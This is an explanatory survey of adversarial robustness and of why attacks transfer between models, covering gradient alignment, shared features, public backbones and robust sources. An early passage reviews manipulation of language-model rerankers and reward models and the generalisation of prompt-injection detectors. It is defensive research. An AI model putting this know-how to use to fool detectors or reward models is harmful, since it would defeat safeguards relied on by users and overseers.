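Robustness is just as specific to the attack in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied two attacks on detectors that treat program files as images and adapt as malware changes. One attack makes small changes to every pixel, and the other makes a few structural changes that leave the program working. Training on the structural attack gave no protection against the pixel attack, and training on the pixel attack didn't consistently help against the structural one.

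Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar divide in language models that score texts. Their rerankers, which reorder search results, faced two broad kinds of manipulation: small edits to spelling and wording, and the insertion of unrelated sentences. The table shows how often each succeeded:

| Reranker training | Small edits | Inserted sentences |
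|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Against small edits | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| Against inserted text | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Against several attacks | 80.8% | 0.3% |

Training against several attacks gave the broadest protection, and average performance on ordinary search tasks rose slightly. Small edits often succeeded partly because the attacker could make hundreds of them. The divide was less sharp for reward models, which score chatbot answers. Training these models against inserted text reduced the success rate of small edits from 93.3% to 85.0%.

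Detectors of malicious prompts perform worse on new data even when nobody is searching for their weaknesses. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For one model, AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from the training datasets but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the detectors could partly rely on a dataset's style instead of malicious content.

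In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), adding 24 examples to the training set raised accuracy on unseen templates from 80.6% to 97.6%, but the detector still caught fewer than half of the attacks in a public collection of human-written attacks. The added examples also raised its detection of malicious prompts in disguised formats from 23.3% to 96.0%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts in the same formats fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data contained no harmless examples in those formats, so the detector had learned to treat the format itself as a sign of attack.

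## Why attacks transfer between models

Whether an attack built on a source model also fools the target depends on how vulnerable the target is and how similar the two models are. Adversarial robustness measures only the target's vulnerability.

### Gradient length and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) separate the two influences with a linear approximation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* The target model's loss on an input x is ℓ, and the source model's loss on the same input is ℓ̂. The attacker may move x by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε.

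1. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about ⟨δ, ∇ℓ⟩, where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the input.
2. The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ and so raises the source's loss as much as possible. Under the same approximation, the best choice is to move the full distance ε along the source's gradient, so δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖₂.
3. Substituting this δ into the first step gives the rise in the target's loss, with θ for the angle between the two gradients:

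$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\theta$$

The length of the source's gradient cancels out. In a direct attack the source and target are the same model, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖∇ℓ‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer. Two targets attacked with ε = 0.5 show how the two factors combine:

| Target | Gradient length | Cosine with source | Rise in loss, direct attack | Rise in loss, transferred attack |
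|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Target B is more robust to direct attack, but the transferred attack hurts it more. If both targets had the same cosine with the source, A would be more vulnerable to both attacks. Robustness to direct attack therefore predicts transfer well only among targets that are about equally aligned with the source. A rise in loss counts as an error only if it is large enough to change the model's answer.

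In an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the source model's gradient. The target model's loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its own gradient, with a pixel's value subtracted instead of added if the two gradients have opposite signs there.

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the source's loss. A complex source can have bumps in its loss that depend on which examples it was trained on, and an attack that climbs one of these bumps may not affect the target. They measure this variability by training the source on several samples of data and computing the variance of its loss at x.

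They tested all three factors on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting malicious Android apps. For several types of classifier, they trained a simple version and a complex one, using separate examples for the source and target models. Within each type, the complex version had longer gradients and made more errors under direct attack. Gradient lengths were not comparable between types, however. A complex logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

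Attacks also transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients, causing more of the errors that a direct attack would have caused. Simple models were better sources of attacks on average. On the digits, attacks worked about as well when the source model was trained on only a fifth of the usual data, so an attacker may not need much data.

Transferred attacks sometimes do better than direct ones, which the linear approximation rules out because a cosine can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues explain that a source model with a smooth loss can lead the search to a better solution than the target's own irregular loss would.

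Random forests, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, have no useful gradient, but attacks built on other models still fooled them on the digit images. One decision tree classified an image as an 8 if one pixel's value was above 0.002, and an attack changed the result by raising that value from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the Android data, where the attacker could change only a few features and so rarely affected every tree.

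### Bounds on transfer

A linear approximation gives no guarantee, because the gradients may change direction between the original input and the perturbed one. *TRS* (2021) includes proofs that allow for this. They concern targeted attacks, and count a transfer only if both models classify the original input correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label to the perturbed one. The upper bound is:

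$$\Pr[\text{transfer}]\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, and B is the greatest length of any gradient. S̄ is the largest cosine between the models' gradients on any input. The smoothness constant β limits how much a gradient can change per unit of distance, so a smaller β means a smoother model. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has on the attacker's chosen label before the attack. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

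The square root equals the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A perturbation that has to work on both models does best by pointing midway between their gradients, and the wider the angle, the less progress it can make on both. Suppose that ε = 0.5, B = 2, ℓ_min = 2.5 and each model has an average loss of 0.05:

| Largest cosine | β | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
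| 0 | 1 | 18% |
| 0 | 3 | 233%, so no guarantee |

Making the gradients perpendicular more than halves the bound, but the guarantee disappears if the models aren't smooth enough. Gradients that are perpendicular at the original image can point the same way a short distance from it. The boundaries of two irregular models can also be very close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

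The lower bound has the form C − k√(1 − S̲), where S̲ is the smallest cosine between the models' gradients on any input. If C is positive, the bound guarantees some transfer between models with nearly identical gradients. C falls if the models become less accurate or less smooth.

Both bounds depend on the most extreme cosine over all inputs, so a single unusual image can make them uninformative. They are more useful for suggesting how to prevent transfer than for estimating how often it happens. *TRS* applies them to ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks and are harder to fool if an attack on one network fails on the others. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose networks were trained to have gradients perpendicular to each other had 0% accuracy under a direct PGD attack with a radius of 0.01. Training the networks to be smooth as well raised accuracy to 50.5%.

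Smoothness also makes each individual network harder to attack, so reduced transfer accounts for only part of the improvement. But attacks transferred readily between members of an ensemble trained with GAL, an earlier method that reduces the cosine similarity between the models' gradients without enforcing smoothness. This supports the theoretical claim that perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent transfer.

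### Features that models share

The first-order account doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that both models learn the same non-robust features. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

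$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Suppose a faint texture is 0.01 brighter than average in every picture of one class and 0.01 darker in every picture of the other. The texture predicts the class perfectly, but a perturbation of 8/255, or about 0.03, can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a model for using the texture.

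Models that share features have aligned gradients, so an attack on one also affects the other. Suppose one linear model gives weights of (1, 1, 0) to three features and another gives (0, 1, 1). They share one feature, and the cosine between their weights, which are also their gradients, is ½. An ℓ2 attack built on the first model therefore has half the effect on the second that a direct attack of the same size would have. The cosine would be 0 if the models shared no features and 1 if their weights were the same.

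To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a label at random, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. Save the image, which still looks like a dog to a person, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset of such images, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

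The new network classified the ordinary images well. The labels in its training data looked wrong to people, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. The perturbations computed for the first network therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats, and any other network trained on such photographs could learn to use the same patterns.

Robust features could explain some of this accuracy, because perturbing a dog towards "cat" may also add faint traces of robust cat features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a version of the experiment that is less open to this objection. In it, the new label depends on the old one, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". A network that relied on robust features would then learn to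 call dogs cats and would do badly on the ordinary images.

Non-robust features may also overlap with the features people can see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and uses this to build targeted attacks that transfer well. If this is right, two models that learn the same visible pattern may also share the weaknesses that come with it.

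An attacker can sometimes exploit patterns in the data without any source model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), the researchers took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, scaled it to an ℓ2 length of 4, and used it to shift each digit towards the other class:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
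| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The correct labels were still obvious to people, although some images contained a faint trace of the other digit. Since the perturbation was computed from the data alone, four quite different models must have relied on some of the same differences between the classes. The convolutional network relied on them least. The same method worked on Android malware, where changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a deep network's to 72%.

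The same paper also measured how many independent attacks two models share. On average, about 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations fooled one deep network trained on handwritten digits, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. For a convolutional network, the averages were 15 and 2.

### Vulnerable models that do not share attacks

If models share attacks because they share features, two vulnerable models that use different features should not share them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes a case designed to test this. Before any change to the data, a linear and a quadratic model for telling 3s from 7s were both more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then added an artificial signal to two pixels near the centre of each image, allowing pixel values to be negative:

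| First pixel | Second pixel | Product | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | 7 |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 7 |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | 3 |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | 3 |

Neither pixel is informative by itself, but their product identifies the digit perfectly (this is the logical function XOR). A linear model adds up pixel values and can't use the product, so it still relies on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply pixels and learns to rely on the product.

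Both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations. Ordinary attacks on the digit's shape fooled the linear model, and changing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave a second kind of counterexample, which doesn't require altered training data. He constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, because they exploit quirks of that network instead of patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a network can't learn to classify ordinary images from these examples, although it could from their own. They also acknowledge that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

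Both counterexamples show that vulnerable models need not share attacks. They are consistent with the shared-features explanation of transfer, and the XOR case supports it, because transfer stopped once the models used different features. It is less clear how often attacks fail to transfer when nobody has deliberately arranged it. The XOR signal was added to the digits artificially, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset has a similar property. Nakkiran's method produces non-transferring attacks on ordinary networks, but an attacker who wants transfer would not choose it.

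### Shared designs, weights and data

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, one for each combination of six designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. They then attacked 2,000 manipulated images, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so that the detectors would accept them as genuine. They tested the attacks built on each detector against the other 59.

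They used two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several searches. The other, CW-EOT, looks for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of size and added noise. Both fooled the source detector almost every time, but on average they fooled a different detector only 7.2% and 19.5% of the time. The table gives the increase in success, in percentage points, when the source and target had one property in common and the comparison held the other relevant properties fixed:

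| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. Shared design mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training images mattered most for CW-EOT. The similarities that matter most for transfer therefore depend on the attack. A perturbation that survives small rotations and shifts may have to target broader patterns, which would depend more on the data and less on a model's design details. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of alignment, but they didn't measure gradients or internal representations to check. They also trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary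 between training runs.

Two detectors with the same design and pretraining may also have started from the same weights, which would make them much more closely related than a shared design alone. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship directly in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. A backbone is the main part of a network, which turns an image into a list of features for a small final classifier. Many developers adapt a public backbone to their own task, and an attacker can download the same backbone.

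Arakelyan and colleagues adapted 21 public backbones to four image datasets, producing 352 models and about 20,000 pairs of source and target models. They also tried an attack that uses only the public backbone. It changes an image to turn the backbone's features as far as possible from their original direction, without knowing the target's classes or final layers. This attack was often nearly as successful as a direct attack on the target. It did about as well as an attack built on a model with all the same training choices as the target but different weights.

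The attack works well because a developer who trains only the final layers leaves the backbone unchanged, so any perturbation that distorts the backbone's features also distorts the input to every classifier built on it. When developers retrained all the weights, attacks built on other models from the same backbone became much less effective. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack outperformed a method that searches by querying the target, but they allowed that method only 10 queries per image, which is very few for this kind of search.

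In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that information about the training data or the training process can largely make up for not knowing the model. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers limited protection if its training data and method are public.

### Interference between features

Shared design could also matter because of how networks store features. A network may represent more features than it has internal dimensions, in which case the features overlap. Suppose it stores three features in two dimensions, with each feature's direction 120° from the others. Since the cosine of 120° is −½, adding one unit of the second feature lowers the network's reading of the first by half a unit. An attacker can therefore weaken the evidence for the first feature by adding small amounts of the other two, even if neither is related to the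 correct label.

An attack that exploits a flaw in how a network arranges its features, rather than a useful pattern in the data, could still transfer to another network that arranges its features similarly. This similarity is more likely if the two networks share training data, a design or starting weights. If such attacks do transfer, transfer alone is not evidence that a perturbation contains useful features. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment is more direct evidence, because a network trained on the perturbed, relabelled images learned to classify unperturbed images.

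Several of these explanations could be true at once. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transfer, including gradient similarity, non-robust features and similar decision boundaries. It notes that researchers tested most of these theories on models with weak defences or none, and often with large perturbations. The theories may therefore describe ordinary networks better than adversarially trained ones, whose gradients can differ in both length and direction.

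### Predicting whether one example will transfer

Attack success rates are averages over many examples, but an attacker who has only one attempt needs to know whether a particular example will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue from theory and experiments that predicting this is "practically impossible" for a specific target model that the attacker can't examine. They conclude that researchers have exaggerated the threat from transfer, at least from attackers for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences.

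The first-order account suggests that transfer is hard to predict because an attack's effect on a given image depends on the length and direction of the target model's gradient at that image, neither of which the attacker can compute. Knowing that two models usually have similar gradients helps an attacker choose a source model, but the gradients may still differ on the image being attacked.

Attackers who can try repeatedly are in a much better position. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts on the same image are unlikely to be independent, but the deepfake experiment also found a large benefit from having many sources. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any available source and either attack produced a version that fooled the target:

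| Sources available | Average success |
|---|---|
| One other detector, AutoAttack | 7.2% |
| One other detector, CW-EOT | 19.5% |
| All detectors without the target's exact design or complete set of manipulated training images, both attacks | 64.5% |
| All other detectors, both attacks | 96.4% |

The last two figures are upper limits for these sources and attacks, because they assume that the attacker finds the successful version whenever one exists, which in practice requires feedback from the target. Still, a detector that resists attacks from one source may be vulnerable to those from another, so testing it with a single source can make it seem much safer than it is.

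Developers have access to the target model, so they can choose source models for testing more systematically. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose comparing models by centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs from 0 to 1. They recommend testing with at least one source similar to the target (about 0.55 or more) and one dissimilar to it (about 0.35 or less), then using regression to estimate the overall risk. Earlier work used the same score to estimate attack success rates, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiments on whether their selection of sources gives accurate estimates.

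## How robustness changes the attacks a model receives and produces

Adversarial training affects a model differently when it is the target of a transferred attack than when it is the source. There is a provable limit on how often small perturbations can fool a robust target, wherever they come from. Attacks generated on a robust source may transfer better or worse, depending on how robust the source is and which model the attacker wants to fool.

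### A limit on transferred attacks

Let A be any procedure that turns an input x into a member of the target's perturbation set S(x). It may use one source model, a hundred, or none. As with shifted inputs that stay inside S(x), whenever the target f misclassifies A(x), x counts towards robust error. Therefore:

$$\Pr[f(A(x))\neq y]\le R_S(f)$$

A transferred attack can't cause more errors than the best direct attack, because a direct attacker can use the same perturbations. This is the only guaranteed link between a model's adversarial robustness and attack transfer. For example, a target with a robust error of 30% gets at least 70% of transferred examples right, even if the source model is unknown.

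Some studies measure an attack's success rate only on images that the target classified correctly before the attack. If the target's ordinary error is e, this success rate is at most (R_S(f) − e)/(1 − e). For example, with an ordinary error of 20% and a robust error of 60%, a transferred attack can fool the target on at most half of the images it originally got right.

A model's robust error is an upper limit on its error under attack, but only for attacks within the perturbation set used to measure it. A robust error of 30% at 4/255 also limits the error at 2/255 to 30%, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, but it doesn't limit the error at 16/255.

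It also requires the true robust error, which a direct attack may underestimate. This happened where Demontis and colleagues' transferred attacks beat their direct ones. Only a certificate guarantees an upper bound on the error.

A target's robust error limits how many errors it can make under transferred attacks, but it does not rank targets by how many they will make. A target with a robust error of 30% may make more of these errors than one with 50%, as long as both stay below their own limits.

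### Transferred attacks on leading defences

In practice, transferred attacks often fall far below the limit. Djilani and colleagues took nine defended ImageNet networks from RobustBench and attacked each directly with AutoAttack. They then tried ten transfer attacks built on an undefended network, also at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack changes the target's answer, and the last column gives the most successful of the ten:

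| Defended target | Direct attack | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | 43.8% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet50 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| ViT-S with convolutional layers | 34.8% | 1.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Ensemble of ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 25.5% | 2.7% |

The best of these attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended ResNet50. Against the defended networks, no transfer attack from the undefended source succeeded on more than 21% of images, even with much larger perturbations (16/255) and five times as many search steps.

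Networks that were more robust to direct attacks were mostly more robust to transferred ones. One exception was the ensemble, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It did best of the nine against direct attacks but about as badly as the weakest defences against transferred attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks built on ordinary networks exploit the ordinary network in the ensemble.

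These attacks all came from an undefended source, and a robust source changes the results a great deal. The next table uses a version of PGD with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. Both sources have the same design, and the radius is again 4/255:

| Target | Undefended source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet50 | 51.6% | 16.0% |
| Defended ResNet18 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
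| Defended ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| Defended Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| Ensemble | 2.0% | 7.6% |

The robust source is much worse for attacking the undefended network and much better for attacking the defended ones. Consistent with this, the defended networks' gradients on 1,000 images aligned more closely with those of robust sources than with those of undefended ones, even when the networks' designs were very different.

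Which models an attack transfers to seems to depend on the source's current robustness rather than on whether the source was ever adversarially trained. The LGV attack first trains the source for a few more rounds at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it. As a side effect, this extra training reduced the robust source's accuracy under AutoAttack to zero. Attacks from it then behaved like attacks from an undefended network, succeeding 81% of the time against the undefended ResNet50 but only 1.6% of the time against Swin-L.

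Even with a robust source model, transferred attacks succeeded much less often than direct ones. The best transferred attack on Swin-L succeeded 12.6% of the time, about half the direct rate, and it needed feedback from the target to weight its several source models.

### Slightly robust sources

A source doesn't have to be either undefended or highly robust. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested ten versions of ResNet50 with ℓ2 training radii from 0 to 5. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target class for each and perturbations of up to 16/255. These are the success rates for three of the sources:

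| Undefended target | Training radius 0 | Training radius 0.1 | Training radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception (convolutional) | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer that matches images to text) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Training the source model at a radius of 0.1 nearly doubled the attack's success rate on two of the convolutional networks and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. That radius is tiny compared with the attack itself, which can move a 224 × 224 colour image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 24.3. For convolutional targets, success peaked at a training radius of about 0.1 and fell at larger radii. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust source does not use many of the non-robust features that undefended targets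 rely on, so attacks on it do not change those features.

They tested this by altering one image until the source represented it almost identically to a second, unrelated image. If the source and target use the same features, the target should also represent the two images similarly. With VGG16 as the target, the cosine between the two representations was 0.33 for an undefended source, 0.53 for a source trained at a radius of 0.1, and 0.33 again at a radius of 5. The cosine rose and fell similarly for the other targets. An undefended network therefore shares fewer features with other undefended networks than a slightly robust one does.

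Results differed for adversarially trained targets. When Springer and colleagues attacked networks trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, adversarial examples from undefended sources didn't transfer, and attacks succeeded substantially more often as the source became more robust. This agrees with Djilani and colleagues' finding. However, all of Springer and colleagues' ImageNet sources were ResNet50s, so the best radius may differ for other architectures.

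*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no such relationship. It ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and uses one picked at random from each tenth of the ranking as a source of attacks. Correlations between a source's robustness and the transfer of its attacks range from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten sources, a correlation of 0.5 isn't statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. A rise followed by a fall could also produce a correlation near zero. Still, the result counts against the rule that more robust models always make better sources.

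### Attacks between robust models

The strongest claim that robust models endanger each other comes from *Defense That Attacks*. Its researchers adversarially trained 36 network designs and compared them with standard versions of the same designs. For the main experiment, they chose four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets. Using both versions of each gave eight sources and sixteen targets. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 16/255, using a method that averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels. The targets' average accuracy on the attacked images was:

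| | Robust target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust source | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard source | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks from robust sources did more damage to both robust and non-robust targets, and robust targets did worst against them. *Defense That Attacks* concludes that adversarial training teaches different models the same features and so gives them a shared weakness. If so, widespread adversarial training could make each model harder to attack directly but more useful for creating attacks on the others.

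Robust sources had a smaller advantage when the source and target were closely related. Attacks made on a standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of a standard DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while attacks made on the robust version reduced it only to 12.0%. An attacker who knows the target's design may therefore be better off with a standard source.

The result for standard targets appears to conflict with Djilani and colleagues' finding that robust sources were much worse against an undefended network. But *Defense That Attacks* trained its sources at a radius of only 2/255, whereas Djilani and colleagues chose one of the most robust networks that worked with all their attacks. The attacks were also four times as large. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

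### Ordinary accuracy and attack size

Part of the difference between 13% and 27% has a simpler explanation than shared weakness. The robust targets were already less accurate on the unaltered images, with an average of 64.3% compared with 78.3% for the standard ones. Taking this into account gives:

| Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share of original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 51.2 points | 80% |
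| Robust to standard | 51.7 points | 66% |
| Standard to robust | 16.2 points | 25% |
| Standard to standard | 45.4 points | 58% |

Attacks from robust sources lowered the accuracy of standard and robust targets by the same number of percentage points. Robust targets still lost a larger share of their original accuracy, so differences in original accuracy may not explain the whole gap. Those differences can't explain the effect of changing the source, because the targets are the same in both rows of the original table. Replacing standard sources with robust ones lowered the robust targets' accuracy under attack from 48% to 13%, which is the best evidence for a shared weakness.

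The attack radius of 16/255 limits what we can conclude from that evidence, because it was eight times the training radius and the robust targets had little robustness left at much smaller radii. Under direct PGD attack, the eight robust targets averaged 36% accuracy at 2/255 and 10% at 5/255. The direct attack at 5/255 did more damage than the transferred attack at 16/255. At 16/255, the targets' robust error is probably close to 100%, so almost any transfer success rate, including the one observed, is consistent with the limit on transfer.

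At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues' robust source still made attacks on defended networks several times more successful, so robust models do seem to share some weakness at more usual perturbation sizes. But success rates of about 10% are a much smaller problem than a fall in accuracy to 13%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also warns that lenient test conditions can overestimate genuine transfer. In one such test, plain PGD on a robust Swin-B succeeded 78.5% of the time on average across four targets, without any of the techniques developed to improve transfer.

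### Perturbations that change the true label

All these success rates are valid only if the attacked images still have their original labels, which is doubtful for attacks on robust models. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) divide perturbed images into those that a person would still give the original label (oracle-invariant) and those that a person would label differently (oracle-sensitive). They argue that attacks on ordinary models mostly produce oracle-invariant images, while large attacks on robust models tend to produce oracle-sensitive ones.

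Their argument uses a toy model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.9, say, and equals −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each a Gaussian number with mean αy and variance 1. Take d = 10,000 and α = 0.03:

1. An ordinary classifier can average the weak features. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time.
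2. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier is now wrong more than 99% of the time, although the strong feature hasn't changed.
3. A robust classifier can use only the strong feature. It is right 90% of the time, and an attacker has to move that feature by more than 1 to change its answer.

If people rely on the strong feature, the attack in step 2 doesn't change the image's apparent class, but a successful attack on the classifier in step 3 does. The toy model doesn't establish that people rely on the strong feature, though. In Tramèr and colleagues' example, the feature that was hard to perturb was the spurious one, so an attack on it would leave the true label unchanged. We have to look at images to find out which case applies to real networks.

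Addepalli and colleagues show several examples of attacks that change which class an image resembles. An attack at 16/255 makes a CIFAR-10 frog look partly like a deer, and at 32/255 many of the attacked images clearly look like another class. Low-contrast images change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. These examples support the argument but don't show how common such changes are. Their training method uses the model's own prediction as a substitute for the human label on heavily perturbed images, so it can't provide an independent check either.

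In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured the effect on people. They perturbed ImageNet photographs using a standard ResNet50 and versions trained at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The researchers included simple pictures of circles and triangles to correct for random answers.

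At an ℓ2 size of 30, perturbations from the network trained at radius 3 changed about 90% of people's answers, while those from the standard network had almost no effect. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same size limit, didn't work. Showing the pictures for as long as 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on brief viewing.

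A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and not much larger than the 24.3 that an attack at 16/255 allows. The robust sources in *Defense That Attacks* were also trained at a similar ℓ2 radius, since changing every pixel value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 3. It is therefore plausible that many of the paper's attacked images no longer showed their original class.

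The comparison isn't exact. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, as in *Defense That Attacks*, were considerably worse at steering people towards a chosen category. Disrupting people also took perturbations about twice as large as disrupting a second robust network to the same degree. On the other hand, ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many similar breeds and species, and turning one dog breed into another may take a smaller change than turning a dog into a crab.

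This objection applies less to other results. At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues' perturbations have an ℓ2 size of at most 6.1. Springer and colleagues used 16/255, but their best source model for convolutional targets was trained at a radius of 0.1. In Gaziv and colleagues' study, even perturbations from the network trained at radius 1 affected people much less than those from the network trained at radius 3.

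### Transfer or correct relabelling

If an attack on a robust source turns a frog into something that people call a deer, a target that answers "deer" is right, but the usual measure counts a successful transfer. The possible outcomes are:

| People see | Target answers | Usual measure | Correct interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Deer | Successful transfer | Successful transfer |
| Deer | Deer | Successful transfer | Correct relabelling |
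| Deer | Frog | Failed transfer | Invariance adversarial example |
| Deer | Truck | Successful transfer | An error, but on an image with a new label |
| No clear object | Anything but frog | Successful transfer | No correct answer to compare with |

Scoring attacked images by the class people see in them, rather than by their original label, could change the results considerably. Suppose a target model gives the original label for 260 of 2,000 attacked images, an accuracy of 13%. If people see a new class in 800 of the images and the model agrees with them on 500, those 500 answers are also correct. Assuming people still see the original class in all 260 images, the model's real accuracy is 760 out of 2,000, or 38%.

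Attacks from robust sources should transfer well to robust targets whether the models share a weakness and make the same mistake, or correctly relabel an image that has really changed. *Defense That Attacks* supports its interpretation with maps of the pixels that influence each model's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and background. But an attack that alters the head, body and legs may well alter what people see, so these maps are consistent with either explanation.

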